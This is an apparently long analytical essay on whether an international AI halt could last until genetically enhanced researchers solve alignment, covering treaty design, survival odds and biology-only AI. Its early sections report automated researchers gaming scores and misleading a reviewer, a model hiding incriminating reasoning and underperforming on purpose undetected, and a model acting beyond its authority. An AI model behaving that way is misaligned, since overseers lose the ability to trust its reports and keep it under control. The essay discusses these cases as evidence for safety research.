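2. Five automated researchers, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, propose ways to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses the test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger AI.
4. Each approved method trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
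5. A separate program scores the result on three to five public tests. The automated researchers see the scores and one another's findings, then try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. A method that raises a model from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test closes 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75%. The researchers combine the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if there is even one test on which it brings no improvement.

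Anthropic reports that the automated researchers made progress on all ten failures, covering between 26% and 96% of the distance. Their best methods also improved behaviour on a test the researchers had never seen, and usually did so in new scenarios that another AI invented to provoke the bad behaviour. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared automated researchers with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. But each human idea got a single attempt, while the automated winner was the best of roughly 150, some of which were bound to be lucky. On deception, the automated researchers covered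 85% of the distance and the average human proposal covered 20%, but Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The team doesn't treat the human and automated results as directly comparable. An earlier version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The team has since dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures.

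In another trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had been through little of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 covered 65% of the distance, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

A halt like MIRI's would allow unenhanced researchers to do much of this computing. A chip of the kind used does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a half-hour run takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One such run for each of the 1,601 methods the automated researchers proposed would total about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the draft treaty requires a report. Access to the automated researchers might be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues would have governments control any finished model that could automate much of AI research, so a halt on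 those terms could forbid the most useful tool that alignment researchers have.

But the experiment barely addresses the question of recognition. Chen and colleagues chose failures for which people had already written tests, and say their results may not carry over to work that is hard to supervise. They add that no test exists for failures that are very rare or that only appear in more capable models. The automated researchers' proposals were also similar to one another. Of those aimed at the habit of agreeing with users, 98% used the same basic technique, so a flaw in it would have affected nearly all of them.

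Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but ten imitated the format of the tests and eight tried to mislead the reviewer. Some did more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

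### What went wrong with the newest models

That warning soon looked reasonable for another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. But it was also harder to monitor, because it had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without being caught.

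OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model would attack beyond its authorised target when the task was hard or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Yet before the end of the month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this kind of behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to act beyond its authority without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI still had to find out why it had got worse at staying within limits.

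OpenAI's staff had a training method that appeared to work and a model that scored perfectly on their test, but the next model still failed. Similarly, after a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment in its models, and it couldn't identify a single root cause.

These setbacks partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because experts were surprised by systems far weaker than a superintelligence. They also show that unenhanced people can notice some failures and hold a product back. OpenAI's researchers were trying to keep up with a model that changed every few weeks or months, whereas researchers in a halt could spend years studying one that stayed the same. The failures are therefore better evidence about the effects of the race than about what people could do without it.

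We can't infer from these failures, or from the success of the automated researchers, whether ordinary people could recognise an aligned superintelligence. In both cases somebody could run the model, look at what it did and try again, which nobody can safely do with an AI that is able to take over.

### Whether enhanced researchers would do better

If ordinary researchers can't recognise a solution, enhanced ones may not be able to either. Many of the world's best physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find the particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry, but it has found none. These physicists are probably the closest thing we have to enhanced researchers, and they still needed an experiment to learn that they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that enhanced researchers would need to be better than this.

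One sceptic asked why researchers with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI with an IQ of 400. The reply, a common one, was that they would only have to design its motives. It is fair to distinguish this from outthinking the AI. A chess engine's programmers play far worse than it does, but they know its goal because they wrote down what counts as winning.

Nobody can write down human values as neatly as the rules of chess, however, and a superintelligence might rewrite itself. The enhanced researchers would have to know that its motives would survive changes they couldn't follow. The sceptic worried that an AI might think more deeply as it grew smarter, change its values, conclude that it couldn't persuade anyone and start to deceive people. A supporter of genetic enhancement hoped that sufficiently intelligent researchers would find basic principles that hold at any level of intelligence.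 So the objection is wrong about control, but it is right that the researchers would have to prove the AI's motives would last, and we don't know whether an IQ of 200 is enough for that.

One objection to relying on enhanced humans is that nobody can take a brain apart and verify what it will do, any more than they can with a neural network. If we have to understand a system piece by piece before trusting it with great power, we can't trust enhanced humans either. And if people can become much more intelligent without their motives going wrong, perhaps a well-behaved AI can too. Another critic argued that AI might even be safer, because engineers can build it from separate parts that check one another, while a brain's parts are tangled together and it is good at fooling itself.

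The usual reply is that people already have human motives, and moderate changes to the brain should preserve them. Having AIs check each other also has a weakness. Researchers reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

I find the reply convincing for small changes and less so for large ones.

How far we could trust enhanced researchers depends partly on how they were enhanced. Selecting or editing embryos would combine genetic variants that ordinary people already carry, and the children would grow up in families as other children do. Their motives should therefore be fairly familiar, although nobody has combined so many of the variants in one person. Implants and uploads would alter the mind more directly. Commenters on the MIRI update pointed out that an upload would also depend completely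 on whoever owned the server. That means trusting the researcher would require trusting the owner too.

Visible altruism and slow change reassure Yudkowsky and Soares about enhanced people but not about AI. They can defend treating the two differently, because people have known one another for a very long time. But a clever person can fake altruism just as an AI can, and many people in history seemed decent until they had power. The premise that enhanced people already have human motives is a good reason to prefer them to AIs as researchers, but not to leave them unsupervised.

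### How many people, and how far above today's best

If the greatest scientists have an IQ of about 190, though nobody has measured this, then 15 points above them is 205, the level Benson-Tilsen aims for. He calculates that reaching it from an average IQ would take an increase of about 20 standard deviations in today's genetic scores, far beyond anything researchers can check.

The number of enhanced people matters because they would have to catch one another's mistakes. A programme that gave every child the same favourable variants, teachers and theories of alignment might produce brilliant people who all miss the same errors, so their agreement would mean very little. A safer programme would include several groups that had learned the subject separately. Five groups of 50 would require 250 researchers, or 2,500 children if one enhanced person in ten chose to work on alignment. These numbers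 are a rough guess, but a handful of enhanced researchers wouldn't be enough.

The argument also assumes that alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers to solve in a few decades, but not too hard for people with an IQ of 205. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary researchers would succeed during a long halt, a 30% chance that only enhanced ones would, and a 20% chance that neither would. Enhancement then raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. Someone closer to Yudkowsky might put the same chances at 5%, 45% and 50%, so enhancement would raise the chance of success from 5% to 50%. Both have good reason to fund enhancement during a halt, but only the second would need to wait for enhanced researchers.

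Enhanced researchers might also conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. One commenter imagined an AI with an IQ of 250 that wants only to make paperclips and needs a smarter ally to protect them. If it couldn't work out how to align that ally, it would presumably refuse to build it and try to stop its rivals from building one. It would be valuable if enhanced humans understood the problem well enough to reach the same conclusion, but governments would then have to maintain the halt without knowing when it could end.

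## How long the halt would have to last

The 35-year halt calculated from Bostrom's model is the sum of four periods. Scientists have to develop a working way to enhance embryos, mothers have to bear the first children, the children have to grow up and train, and then they need time to solve alignment. Only the length of a pregnancy is well known, and the other three figures are guesses.

### Making and raising the researchers

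In early 2025, GeneSmith estimated that the technology would take five to eight years to develop with enough funding. A supporter of genetic enhancement, arguing online with a sceptic, gave a 50% chance of a working method within three to five years and thought a global effort could produce one in about two years. The sceptic thought even a global effort would take at least ten. These are all informal guesses, and the shorter ones come from people who want the technology to exist.

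By the end of 2025, biologists had carried out some of the steps needed for enhancement in people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited one gene in several embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Two mothers gave birth to three children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His edits did not match the protective variant he was trying to copy, and strong enhancement would probably require hundreds of accurate edits to one genome. Some parents have also had children from embryos chosen by genetic score, which adds a few IQ points at best.

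Scientists could make hundreds of changes more easily in stem cells, which they can grow in quantity and check before use. They would then have to turn an edited stem cell into an egg or sperm. Japanese researchers made eggs from mouse stem cells in 2016 and got live pups, but nobody had done the same with human cells by the end of 2025. In 2024 a team at Kyoto University reported that it had made precursors of eggs and sperm by taking human stem cells through much of the chemical resetting that Benson-Tilsen sees as the main obstacle. In 2025 a team in Oregon made 82 eggs by a different method, moving the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and prompting it to shed half its chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the eggs grew into six-day embryos, which had abnormal chromosomes.

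Given these results, two years looks much too short for a working method, and four is optimistic. Animal tests alone could take four years, because macaque monkeys need about that long to reach adulthood. A monkey grown from a cell edited in the first year would barely be an adult when clinics began treating people. The timeline also depends on funding. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for work on human self-enhancement, which is tiny compared with what governments could spend if they wanted enhanced researchers to help end a halt.

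The supporter in the online exchange allowed more than 15 years for the children to grow up. A commenter who saw enhancement as a secondary strategy estimated 20 to 25 years from birth to active research, and someone who expected AI to automate everything before then estimated 25 to 30. Some people are ready early, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, who finished his doctorate at about 21. For the research itself, Yudkowsky and Soares speak only of years or decades.

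Two illustrations show how these guesses add up. Neither is a forecast.

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Working technology | 4 years | 15 years |
| Birth | 1 year | 1 year |
| Growing up and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| Research | 10 years | 20 years |
| Total | 35 years | 61 years |

A cautious government would probably take longer than the time in the fast column. It might want to watch a few enhanced children until they were, say, five before letting clinics produce the thousands needed for a research field, which would add about six years to either total. Governments could save time by doing the biology before the halt, as GeneSmith advises. If clinics were ready to start when the treaty came into force, the halt would need to last 31 years in the fast case and 46 in the slow one. Preparation can't shorten the time children take to grow up, and a 46-year halt would outlast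 the careers of nearly everyone who negotiated it.

### Enhancing adults and uploading them

Enhanced adults could start work almost at once, so an adult method would beat the fast timetable if it were ready within 25 years, and the slow one if ready within 41. That allows plenty of time, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that any adult method will produce a large enough gain. Even his optimistic upper limit for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations.

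Still, a gain of that size might be enough for people who are already exceptional. Somebody with an IQ of 160 who gained three standard deviations would reach 205, the level Benson-Tilsen wants. But the gain may be smaller for such people, since they presumably have many of the favourable variants already.

Adult enhancement is distantly related to an existing gene therapy, in which doctors inject a virus carrying a working gene into the brains of children with a rare enzyme deficiency. Some of those children have learned to sit or walk as a result. The therapy adds one gene to a small part of the brain, whereas adult enhancement would mean changing many genes in billions of cells. No one has raised a healthy adult's intelligence that way.

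People with paralysis have also used implants with about a thousand electrodes to move a cursor by thinking. Benson-Tilsen warns in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't simply add a million more. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections than linking distant areas of one brain, and he thinks experimenters could probably try it soon. But he isn't sure it would make anyone much better at hard philosophical problems. He also mentions drugs that might return an adult brain to a more childlike way of learning, which he hasn't studied closely, and transplants of more than 100 million lab-grown neurons, which nobody yet knows how to grow well.

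In 2023 Yudkowsky preferred uploading to genetic engineering because he thought engineered children wouldn't grow up in time. Uploading would also shorten the research stage. An upload that ran 100 times faster than a living person could do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, if the work didn't depend on slow experiments. The difficulty is developing uploading in the first place. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out the slow processes inside neurons, which Benson-Tilsen thinks are essential to thought.

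Benson-Tilsen says that testing a whole emulated brain would be extremely expensive, and that researchers would struggle to check its parts because they wouldn't know what each part should do. They would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the simulation run. He worries most about the deep brain structures that shape what people care about, which vary more than the cortex and would be harder to model. An upload might therefore think well but want strange things, which would defeat the purpose of using a human. The halt would also hinder the work, because an emulated brain would almost certainly need more than the 16 advanced chips that MIRI's draft would let anybody hold outside a monitored site, and officials might reasonably treat the project as AI research.

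Benson-Tilsen's overview begins with a summary table of numbers, but he stresses that he made them up, so they can't support a timetable. He does say that humanity probably has time for the germline route, by which he seems to mean some decades. If he is right about the biology, adult enhancement may still be worth trying, but governments shouldn't plan a shorter halt because of it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

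A treaty that lasts 35 years needs more than a limit on training runs. MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025 according to its *Summary* (2026), makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council, which can add others. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

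Intelligence agencies and police would first find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how large data centres were using them. Scher and colleagues think this could work because the chips are expensive and few companies make them.

Governments would also watch the researchers. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished anyone who did forbidden research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had left the field, track where they went to work, and place auditors in organisations that looked risky. The closest precedent is a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear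 scientists in peaceful jobs so that nobody hired them to build bombs. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

A country that suspected a secret project could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and the United States and China would both sit on it, so either could presumably block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two countries gather their own intelligence, and by letting any member act alone against a project it has good evidence of. A member could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes, and the others would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of war.

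The agreement would have no end date. The council would review it every three years and could weaken the rules only by consensus. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, as an example of why the barrier to leaving should be so high.

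Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary, but concede that this "may not be practical". Countries outside it might build superintelligence, or a member government might do so in secret. The leaders of the remaining countries might then have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing a rival they suspect. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their rules would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them then, but that new methods of AI development could make the rules less effective. They were already worried that companies were getting better results by giving trained models more time to think, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. No government has adopted the rules since.

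### The odds that a halt survives

If a halt has the same chance c of collapsing every year, the chance that it survives n years is (1 − c)ⁿ, which falls quickly even when c is small.

| Length of halt | What it would allow | 1% a year | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | About as long as Plan A's delay | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 25 years | Enhanced researchers start work (fast) | 78% | 60% | 28% |
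| 30 years | | 74% | 55% | 21% |
| 35 years | They finish (fast) | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| 41 years | Enhanced researchers start work (slow) | 66% | 44% | 12% |
| 61 years | They finish (slow) | 54% | 29% | 4% |

A halt would have an even chance of lasting 35 years if its risk of collapsing each year were just under 2%. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about 0.3%.

Past treaties are the only evidence about which column is right. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements that a halt would resemble. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships until it lapsed in 1936, after Japan gave notice. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences indefinitely, but the United States withdrew 30 years later. The same two powers signed the START agreement on nuclear weapons in 1991,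 and a successor agreement expired in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer are still in force.

Three of these six arrangements have ended, counting START and its successor as one. Those three lasted about 73 years in total, and the other three have lasted about 144 so far, which makes three endings in 217 years, or about 1.4% a year. Counting only the arms limits between the strongest rivals gives three endings in 73 years, or about 4% a year. A halt would have a 61% chance of lasting 35 years at the first rate and a 24% chance at the second. Six treaties are far too few for a reliable rate, and choosing different ones would change it, but the answer seems to lie between the columns of the table.

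The treaties that have survived also make a halt's odds look better than they are. Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that his country had broken the ban on biological weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three are widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The world has survived these failures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it wouldn't survive one secret superintelligence, so a halt could fail even if nearly every member kept its promises.

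None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets specific conditions for ending it altogether. Finke proposes a shorter agreement for AI, lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice, because members would need to be able to respond if an outsider built a frontier data centre. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built one.

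An agreement that needs two-year extensions might be easier to sign than one with no end date, but harder to keep in force. Reaching 35 years would take 15 extensions, and even if each had a 95% chance of going through, the chance that all did would be about 46%. Under MIRI's draft, the agreement continues unless somebody acts to end it, which matters a good deal once the people in charge have changed several times.

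### Better algorithms and more chips

Assuming a constant yearly risk of collapse is a simplification. Collapse should be less likely in the early years, when governments still remember why they signed, but cheating would get cheaper over time. If the risk started at 1% a year and rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, the halt would have an 86% chance of lasting ten years and a 38% chance of lasting 35.

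Algorithms are the main reason to expect such a rise. Scher and colleagues distinguish steady threefold yearly gains from sudden ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. A discovery like that could come without warning. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also find a way to build AI with much less computing power, and the draft's designers accept that intelligence agencies could easily miss such a group.

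The steady gains may also be faster than the draft assumes. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the cost of matching an existing model might be falling by as much as a factor of 60 a year. This catch-up progress probably couldn't continue at that rate through a halt, because companies that catch up often learn from stronger models, and there would be no new ones to learn from.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past improvements in AI methods, works out how many needed less computation than a given limit, and concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Most of the slowdown would therefore have to come from the research ban in MIRI's draft, which would need to work extremely well for the halt to last long.

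If the ban cut progress to a tenth of its old pace, efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of tripling, which would add up to a factor of 47 over 35 years. To keep the halt as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2 × 10²². They would also have to cut the number of advanced chips anyone could hold without inspection from 16 to about a third of one, roughly equivalent to a single top gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and don't think they should. If the old pace had really been 60 times a year, even a hundredth of it would add up to a factor of four over the same 35 years.

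Growing numbers of chips could also make a halt harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both paused. Each can trust the other only while it would have time to respond after discovering a secret project. That time shrinks as the stock of chips grows, because a secret project would reach the frontier sooner. Inspectors then have to look harder and spend more, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the deal.

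In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After a two-year pause it would need less than six, because chips double every six months. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would stay worthwhile for 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the deal would be impossible from the start. If both countries did matched safety research that the other could verify, cooperation would stay worthwhile for 25.5 months. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of these periods.

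Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs to each country are assumptions. The example already assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so a lack of fear doesn't explain why cooperation ends so soon. The assumption that the stock of chips keeps growing is more doubtful. AI companies that couldn't train larger models might buy fewer chips, though they would still want some to serve customers. If the stock stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but doesn't forbid making them. MIRI considered scrapping existing chips and factories, an idea that also came up in the discussion of Plan A, but chose a milder version so that people could keep using today's AI. That compromise is sensible for a halt of a few years, but Gan's result favours the stricter version for a halt that has to last until enhanced children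 grow up.

### Whether a shorter halt has any value

Since a longer halt is less likely, governments might settle for a shorter one. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One reader complained that their paper doesn't distinguish between the claim that humanity needs to halt for decades and the claim that it might need to. The reader accepted only the weaker claim, and thought a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research. The draft is consistent with the weaker claim, because leaders could lift the halt early if alignment turned out to be easier than the halt's designers fear.

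Wei Dai expects much of the benefit of a pause to come late. He thinks a good future depends on solving several separate problems, and failing at any of them could lose most of the future's value. In his example, without a pause humanity has a 50% chance of solving a given problem, and every ten years of pause halve the chance of failure. After x years the chance of success is f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If four such problems must all be solved, the chance of success is f(x)⁴. The last column of the table extends his example to ten problems.

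| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems | Ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| 40 years | 97% | 88% | 73% |

If there is only one problem to solve, the first decade of a pause helps the most, and each later decade helps half as much as the one before. With four problems, the second decade helps slightly more than the first. With ten, the first decade adds very little and the third adds the most. The argument depends on how many problems there are and whether progress on one helps with the others. Even with four problems, a ten-year pause makes success five times as likely, so Dai's example isn't a reason to turn down a short pause when a long one isn't available.

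His other reasons relate more directly to enhancement. Enhanced people would arrive in groups as each generation matured, and each group might greatly speed up the work. Humanity might also come to understand the situation well enough to make a good decision about AI, perhaps to go on pausing until the risk was acceptable. The last bit of time before it reached that understanding would be very valuable, because stopping just short would waste most of the effort.

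On the fast timetable, if a halt collapsed in its twentieth year, the oldest enhanced children would be about 15 and could contribute very little to the race that followed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost nothing from unenhanced researchers, so they would see this as close to total failure. Someone who trusts ordinary researchers would count it as 20 useful years. A collapse could also leave things worse than an orderly end would, because companies and armies would start again with better chips and no agreed rules.

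In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that learns nothing during a pause can still end up safer, because it resumes with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level on the way up. This result holds only for pauses that begin before month 12.8 of development, and it assumes that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than that, a rapid catch-up could add risk, as Belrose and others fear.

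Another weakness of a short halt with a fixed end date, Finke warns, is that companies confident it would expire would spend the time preparing to expand, and would lobby against renewal as the date approached. Bostrom would also count the deaths during the wait, which weigh much more heavily against a long halt than a short one.

Governments wouldn't have to decide the total length of the halt before signing. After ten years they would know whether inspections had caught any violators, how much algorithms had improved despite the ban, and what unenhanced researchers had achieved. On the fast timetable, the first enhanced children would be five years old by then, so doctors would know whether they were healthy but not yet whether they would be exceptionally intelligent.

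## Whether to exempt AI built only for biology

The halt would have to last until enhanced researchers had done their work, so it would be easier to keep if the biology went faster, and AI might speed that up. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that, if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might make a single exception to the moratorium for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text, and would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception and shut everything down if it complicated matters even slightly.

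Yudkowsky didn't explain the exception in the article, which puzzled some readers. One asked online whether an AI working on biology might pick up Darwinian habits and become as dangerous as one trained on text. Another guessed that he meant a program that takes molecular measurements from, say, 10,000 samples and works out which genes control which others, so that scientists could cure cancer or raise human intelligence. The second reader was right about the purpose, since Yudkowsky had human enhancement in mind.

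People call a program like that "AI for biology", but they also use the term for an AI that reasons about medicine and plans experiments as a scientist does, which would be far riskier to exempt. In September 2025, MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considered how somebody might build such an AI. It imagines a single international centre doing all the world's frontier AI research, with orders to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI would rather shut the centre down. If MIRI had to run one, it would have a weak AI read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone.

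An AI built only for biology wouldn't be trained on the papers themselves, because papers mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. Computer programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would probably make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. But filtering the training data would only delay the problem. An AI that keeps getting better at medicine also gets smarter in general, and eventually starts to work out what lies behind the facts it has seen. MIRI thinks the delay might be long enough to cure cancer and many diseases of ageing, but would trust no more than about ten people in the world to run such a project.

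### How to write the rule

A rule about training data comes closest to what Yudkowsky described. Inspectors could apply it almost mechanically to a model trained on DNA, because the data consists of long strings of four letters. They would have to check that the strings really are DNA, since four letters can encode any text and a developer could disguise internet text as a genome. Comparing the data with public genome databases should expose that. The rule is much harder to apply to an AI that needs written knowledge, because somebody has to decide which sentences in a medical paper count as biology.

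Computing power is easier to measure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a threshold that no developer could cross and another that would trigger regulation. But a limit set in FLOP counts an operation on DNA the same as an operation on internet text.

Governments could instead test what the AI can do, as Yudkowsky's condition about talking and planning suggests. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by ability, but they limit computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a new AI's abilities before training it. Their draft would still allow testing of a biology model partway through training, since it lets inspectors request saved copies and order a pause. Inspectors could easily tell whether a DNA model can talk, but planning is harder to detect because nobody can question a model that has no language.

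Researchers could also look inside the model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that a large DNA model had learned internal features matching known biology, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. But finding biology inside a model doesn't prove that nothing else is there. Developers would also be tempted to adjust a model until it passes an ability test. MIRI complains that AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying different patches until it disappears, which favours AIs that hide the signs. So the rule would have to end any project whose model fails the test.

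The last option is a licence for a particular team, model and purpose. It is the only option that controls what people do with the model after training, but it requires an office able to judge licence applications.

### What the draft agreement would allow

Scher and colleagues combine several of these methods. They would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including drug discovery, if the research doesn't advance general abilities. Their limits on training runs would still apply, but the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else its director-general considered safe. An exempt project could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling under supervision. The technical body could also presume approval for projects between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, whose developers would otherwise have to persuade inspectors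 from both the United States and China. Either country could veto an exception. MIRI's later summary describes the exceptions as specialised runs for narrow purposes, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than the director-general's broad discretion.

Some of the leading biology models would need an exception. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter, an adjustable number in the model, for each unit of data. For a DNA model, the unit is one letter. Arc Institute's Evo, published in 2024, has seven billion parameters and was trained on over 300 billion letters, so a single pass through the data took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

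There is only weak evidence of how much computing went into AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The best available is FMAI Hub's *Evo 2*, which puts Evo 2's computing at about 150 times AlphaFold's. EvolutionaryScale published its own computing figure for ESM3, a protein model from 2024.

| Model | Trained on | Approximate FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | DNA | 1.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |
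| AlphaFold | Proteins | 1.5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | At most 4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Just over the ceiling |
| Evo 2, large version | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over the ceiling |

The large version of Evo 2 used nearly as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit on computing alone would ban both, although only DeepSeek-V3 can hold a conversation. A biology team couldn't easily avoid the rules by using 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could hold without inspection, because training the large Evo 2 on them would take about four and a half years at full speed.

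An exemption based on training data would still not address methods that also work for general AI. The Evo models use a new design whose computing needs grow almost in proportion to the length of DNA the model reads, while a standard transformer's grow much faster. A chatbot that read long documents would benefit just as much from this design, and FMAI Hub reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, contributed to Evo 2's version. The draft restricts research that greatly reduces the computing needed for general AI, and it allows only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. Under those rules, an exempt team could train a larger biology model but probably couldn't develop a better design for one.

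Scientists would also keep the models they already have. Evo 2's developers have published its parameters, code and data. Under the draft, anyone could keep using it and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute originally used to train it. The exemption's benefit is therefore limited to what better models would add.

### Which steps AI could shorten

| Step | Could biology-only AI save time? | What else limits the pace |
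|---|---|---|
| Finding variants linked to intelligence | A little | DNA and test scores from many people |
| Working out which variants cause the effect | Probably | Experiments to check the predictions |
| Designing editing tools | Yes | Tests in living cells |
| Turning an edited cell into an embryo | Perhaps | Laboratory work on eggs and early embryos |
| Getting editing tools into adult neurons | Probably | Tests in animals and people |
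| Safety trials | Hardly | Waiting to see what goes wrong |
| Pregnancy, growing up and training | No | The children's age |

Scientists find genetic variants linked to intelligence by comparing many people's DNA with their test results or years of schooling. A better model can't recover results that nobody collected. Governments could probably do more by paying for intelligence tests for volunteers whose DNA is already on file, and this wouldn't require an exemption.

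AI could help more with the next step, finding which variants to edit. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant linked to intelligence may only sit near the one that affects it. That makes little difference when a clinic is choosing among embryos, but gene editing has to change the variant that causes the effect. Evo 2 can predict which mutations damage a gene, including mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without special training for the task. Variants that each shift IQ by a small fraction of a point are much harder to identify, and success with disease mutations doesn't show that the model can find them.

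In 2024 the company Profluent used an AI model trained on natural proteins to design a gene editor that worked in human cells. Strong enhancement needs hundreds of accurate edits, so a tool that damaged less DNA would save a lot of trial and error.

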